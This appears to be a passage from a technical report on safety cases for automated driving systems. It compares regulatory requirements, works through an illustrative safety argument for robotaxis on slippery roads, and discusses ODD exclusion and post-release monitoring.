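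Neurohr's junction would be a good place to first test a safety principle, because the simulator responded to an obstructed view. A developer could rerun the 900 scenes with a rule that lowers the car's speed by a fifth wherever parked cars block the view. If the cyclist appeared at the same distance as before, the braking needed to stop in time would fall by 36%, from about 4.5 to 2.9 m/s². Repeating some of the scenes on a test track with a dummy cyclist would show whether the real car achieves the same reduction.

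## Building one safety argument from the three kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet used causal methods to test a safety principle on real roads, but developers have to write safety cases now. Regulators and standards bodies require evidence about overall risk, particular scenarios, or both, and mostly leave developers to work out how to combine the two.

### What rules and standards require

| Document | Overall risk level | Evidence by scenario or hazard | Status in December 2026 |
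|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Yes, the developer chooses it | Yes | Voluntary standard from 2022 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance only | Guidance only | Voluntary specification from 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Yes, the developer chooses it | Yes | Voluntary standard, third edition from 2023 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Yes | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Yes | Yes | Adopted in June 2026 |
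| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes | Left to later rules | Law since 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 |
| US federal rules | No | Only after release, through recalls | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles |

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the developer has to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For level 3 and above, the standard also suggests setting a risk limit for the whole vehicle and breaking it down into targets for components. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

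ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and validating level 3 and 4 systems. UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Philip Koopman led, lists the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles is the most explicit. It requires a manufacturer to show that the ADS will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and "for each of the safety relevant scenarios". A footnote gives an indicative overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about 30% below the rate on German motorways.

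Confirming such a limit on the road would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU has allowed manufacturers to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. A fleet of that size driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to cover those hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap, but only for cars that park themselves.

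A fleet could meet the overall limit and still be dangerous on slippery roads. If these make up 5% of its operating hours, the death rate on them could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twenty times the limit. The requirement for each scenario only partly solves this problem, because most of the scenarios in the regulation are manoeuvres, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, and any of them can happen on ice. A manufacturer could show that cut-ins are safe on average over all road surfaces even if cut-ins on ice have become more dangerous.

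Other provisions do give an approval authority grounds to ask about ice. The authority must test the car in different environmental conditions within its operational design domain (ODD), on a site whose friction matches the ODD. The manufacturer must also explain how the car stays safe in bad weather. The regulation does not require a causal estimate, but it lets manufacturers choose their own metrics and methods if these show the absence of unreasonable risk.

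The new UN rules consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a technical regulation that also suits countries without such approval. Both require a safety case showing that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). They rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer must also describe how it chose scenarios to cover the situations the car can reasonably be expected to meet. UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would probably take effect about a month later.

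"Competent and careful" can be interpreted in different ways. In May, the UK proposed guidance that would let a manufacturer compare the ADS with a model driver or define the behaviour expected of such a driver (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A model driver is well suited to numerical comparisons, including those of driving on ice.

The UK's Act requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim, like a positive risk balance, concerns the vehicles' causal effect on safety. In 2025, the government announced plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

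In the United States, no federal agency approves an ADS before release. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft UN rules, including the safety case. Each country in the underlying agreement should now start incorporating the technical regulation into its own rules or explain in writing why it cannot. But Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA spent the first half of the year pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers. NHTSA does address single classes of danger, as it did with stopped school buses, but only after the cars are on the road.

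### A worked argument for slippery roads

Suppose a developer wants to run a robotaxi service in a German city where roads are sometimes slippery. The ADS slows down when it detects a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less. The table sets out the safety argument, using invented evidence. The last column gives a defeater for each claim, meaning a finding that would make the claim untenable even if the evidence in the middle column is accurate.

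| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall:** the ADS causes fewer injury accidents in its ODD than careful human drivers | Simulated traffic: 40% fewer (95% interval 25–55%) | The real mix of roads and traffic differs enough from the simulated one to cancel the gain |
| **Mitigation:** slowing down reduces danger on slippery roads | 2,000 pairs of simulated drives: mean highest brake threat number (BTN) falls from 0.70 to 0.45 | The gain comes from snow and wet leaves, and BTN rises on black ice |
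| **Comparison:** with the rule, the ADS is no more dangerous on slippery roads than a careful human driver | A model of a careful driver has a mean highest BTN of 0.50 in the same drives | Careful drivers slow down more on ice than the model does |
| **Graph:** the causal graph contains every important influence on friction and BTN | Two sets of adjustment variables give the same effect of low friction in recorded drives | Air temperature still predicts BTN when the graph implies that it should not |
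| **Metric:** BTN identifies dangerous situations on slippery roads | It exceeded the warning threshold in 270 of 320 recorded near misses | Near misses on ice in which BTN stayed low |
| **Simulator:** it reproduces the effect of low friction | Braking distances within 5% of those on an iced test track at five speeds | A much larger error on a surface not yet tested, such as wet leaves |
| **Detection:** the car misses at most 5% of slippery stretches | It recognized 294 of 300 in time to slow down | Wheels slip repeatedly on roads that the car classified as having good grip |

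The overall claim uses average evidence, and the mitigation claim uses a causal estimate. The simulator makes the road slippery and switches the rule on and off, so the fall of 0.25 is the class-specific reduction, Δ. If the differences between paired drives have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error from chance is 0.013, so the developer should worry much more about the last four rows.

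The argument needs the comparison claim because Δ only compares the car with and without the rule. On slippery roads, the rule changes the ADS from more dangerous than the model driver to slightly safer. If careful drivers had a mean of 0.40 instead of 0.50, Δ would still be 0.25, but the car would be more dangerous than they are even with the rule. The developer could then truthfully claim to have mitigated the risk on slippery roads and still fail to meet the European requirement.

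The simulator carries out the intervention, but the developer still uses the graph to decide what the simulator must include and which conditions to keep the same in each pair of drives. If the graph leaves out that the driver behind also needs more room to stop on ice, the simulated traffic might follow too closely or brake too well, and the developer could miss an increase in rear-end collisions when the car slows down.

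The mitigation and comparison claims both depend on BTN, so a flaw in that metric would defeat both. A flaw in the simulator would also defeat the overall claim, until the developer has enough crash data from the road to support it independently. If the graph, metric, simulator and detection claims each have a 95% chance of being true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. These probabilities would be judgements rather than measurements, but they help to show where more testing would be worthwhile.

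The metric claim would be the hardest to support today, because few near misses on slippery roads have been recorded. A developer with only 30 recorded near misses could still make the mitigation claim in terms of BTN, but not in terms of harm.

The whole argument also assumes that slippery roads belong on a list of dangers that covers the ODD. In their argument for coverage, Galbas and colleagues require that validation find no scenario unknown to the developer. If validation finds one, the developer has to revise the list before relying on it.

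### What a causal estimate adds to an average

Suppose the service has been running for a year without the slowing rule. Slippery roads made up 5% of its driving, and its mean BTN was 0.80 there and 0.20 elsewhere, which gives 0.230 overall. The developer installs the rule, and the next year's overall mean is 0.207. The lower mean supports the claim that driving became less dangerous, but does not show whether the rule was responsible.

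A causal estimate can explain the fall. If the rule lowers the mean by 0.25 on slippery roads, which make up 5% of driving, it accounts for 0.0125 of the fall. The second winter was also milder, and slippery roads made up only 2% of driving. That change accounts for the remaining 0.0105. Just over half of the improvement therefore came from the rule, all of it on slippery roads, and the rest from the weather.

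The developer can also use the explanation to predict the effect of a harsher winter. If slippery roads make up 10% of driving in the third year, the overall mean will be 0.235, compared with 0.260 without the rule. Because 0.235 is slightly higher than the mean before the rule, someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the rule had stopped working.

In the third year, the overall average has risen even though the rule still makes slippery roads less dangerous, so the claim about those roads has to rest on the causal estimate instead. The estimate cannot replace the average in the overall claim, because it covers only a tenth of the driving and the car might have become more dangerous elsewhere for an unrelated reason.

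A developer does not need a causal estimate for every claim. If the safety case claims only that the fleet had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over a given year and area, a sound crash comparison is enough. An average risk reduction can also support a claim about one class if that class accounts for enough of the original risk, but slippery roads rarely account for that much.

### What to do with only an average

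A developer who has tested only the 5-metre rule, and only over all driving, can still use the result. The simplest way is to narrow the claim from "the 5-metre rule makes the car safer on all roads in the ODD" to "the 5-metre rule lowers the mean highest BTN by 0.020 over the simulated mix of drives". The safety case then needs other evidence for its claim about slippery roads, and an assessor can see that this evidence is missing.

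The developer can also report the existing results by class, which requires no new drives. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 simulated pairs took place on slippery roads, where the mean reduction was 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from an increase of 0.013 to a reduction of 0.023, so the rule might help on slippery roads, do nothing or make them slightly more dangerous. This result is too uncertain to support a mitigation claim, but the developer can use it to estimate how much more testing is needed. Reducing the margin of error to 0.005 would take about 6,100 pairs on slippery roads in total.

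If that is impractical, the developer can exclude slippery roads from the ODD or release the car and monitor it. Monitoring alone is a poor substitute for evidence before release, because people near the car bear the risk while the developer collects the data.

### Excluding slippery roads from the ODD

Excluding a condition prevents exposure to it but does not improve the system. A developer that excludes ice must show that the car recognizes ice and can leave it safely, but no longer has to show that the car can provide a normal service on it.

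European rules give manufacturers a reason to choose this option. When another car cuts in, a driverless car with belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a certain limit, whatever the weather. The limit assumes braking at 6 m/s² and is 1.64 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h. Packed snow allows only about 2 m/s², so the car would need about 4.5 seconds to avoid the collision by braking alone. With less time than that, it would have to steer around the other vehicle, which it cannot always do.

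The same rules require the ADS to recognize the limits of its ODD, anticipate leaving the ODD and stop the car safely when it reaches those limits. The non-exhaustive list of conditions it must recognize includes rain, snow, fog and the time of day, but not road friction. A car that checks only for falling snow would miss black ice on a clear night.

Suppose 3% of the service's planned driving is on slippery roads. The car recognizes 90% of these roads and wrongly identifies 5% of other roads as slippery. If it could avoid every road it identified as slippery, driving on slippery roads would fall to 0.3% of the planned total. But almost two thirds of the driving it gave up would have been on roads with good grip. The developer could reduce these false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the car would then drive on more slippery roads.

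The overall detection rate can also obscure poor detection of a particularly dangerous surface. If the car recognizes snow easily but often misses black ice, the slippery roads it still uses will be more dangerous on average than those it avoids. The developer should therefore report detection separately for snow, black ice and wet leaves. The developer also has to show how far ahead the car recognizes each surface, because a warning is of little use once the wheels are slipping.

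Leaving the ODD safely is itself a driving task. Under the EU regulation, the stop is a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the intended braking is normally limited to 4 m/s². A car braking at that rate from 50 km/h stops in 24 metres. On packed snow, it needs about 49 metres, and the driver behind needs more room as well. A developer who excludes ice from the ODD still has to test braking, steering and stopping on it. The car may also need to continue slowly to a safer place instead of stopping in a bend.

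The regulation gives reaching the edge of the ODD as an example of what approval authorities should check. In its feedback on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for a compulsory test of how the car behaves at different types of ODD boundary, including whether it stops correctly. Such a test would provide evidence about slippery roads that neither a crash average nor a weather forecast can supply.

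Keeping the fleet in the depot when ice is forecast avoids many of these problems, but it does not help when ice forms unexpectedly during a trip. It may also shift the risk to human driving, since some passengers will drive themselves over the same icy roads. The developer can therefore claim that the ADS encounters less ice, but that evidence alone does not show that fewer people in the city are hurt on ice.

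### Monitoring after release

The EU requires manufacturers to report serious crashes without delay. They have one month to report other events, including driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. These events directly test an ODD exclusion. If the car repeatedly drives on ice that it should have recognized, the claim that it can detect ice fails even if nobody has been hurt.

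Manufacturers must also report every year, usually with aggregated figures per hour or kilometre. These averages can hide a problem on slippery roads, so developers need to keep their own records for each class. They can use UL 4600's safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the detection claim, the developer could count slippery stretches that the car classified as having good grip, using wheel slip and later inspections to find them. If the car missed only 5% of slippery stretches, the chance of finding 20 or more misses among 200 would be less than 1%.

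Crash data take longer to collect. A fleet would have to drive about 15 million kilometres without a low-friction injury accident to show, at 95% confidence, that it has fewer of them than human drivers in German cities (203 per billion kilometres). Five hundred cars driving 200 kilometres a day would cover that distance in five months. But if those months ran from April to August, the result would show almost nothing about ice. If the service stops on icy days, the human benchmark must leave out the same days, or the comparison will favour the fleet because it did not drive on them.

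The developer also needs to decide in advance what to do when an indicator crosses its threshold. If the car misses too much black ice, the operator could suspend the service whenever frost is likely until engineers have fixed the fault and tested the fix. Waymo took about two months to find its school-bus fault, and a similar delay on icy roads could last most of a winter.
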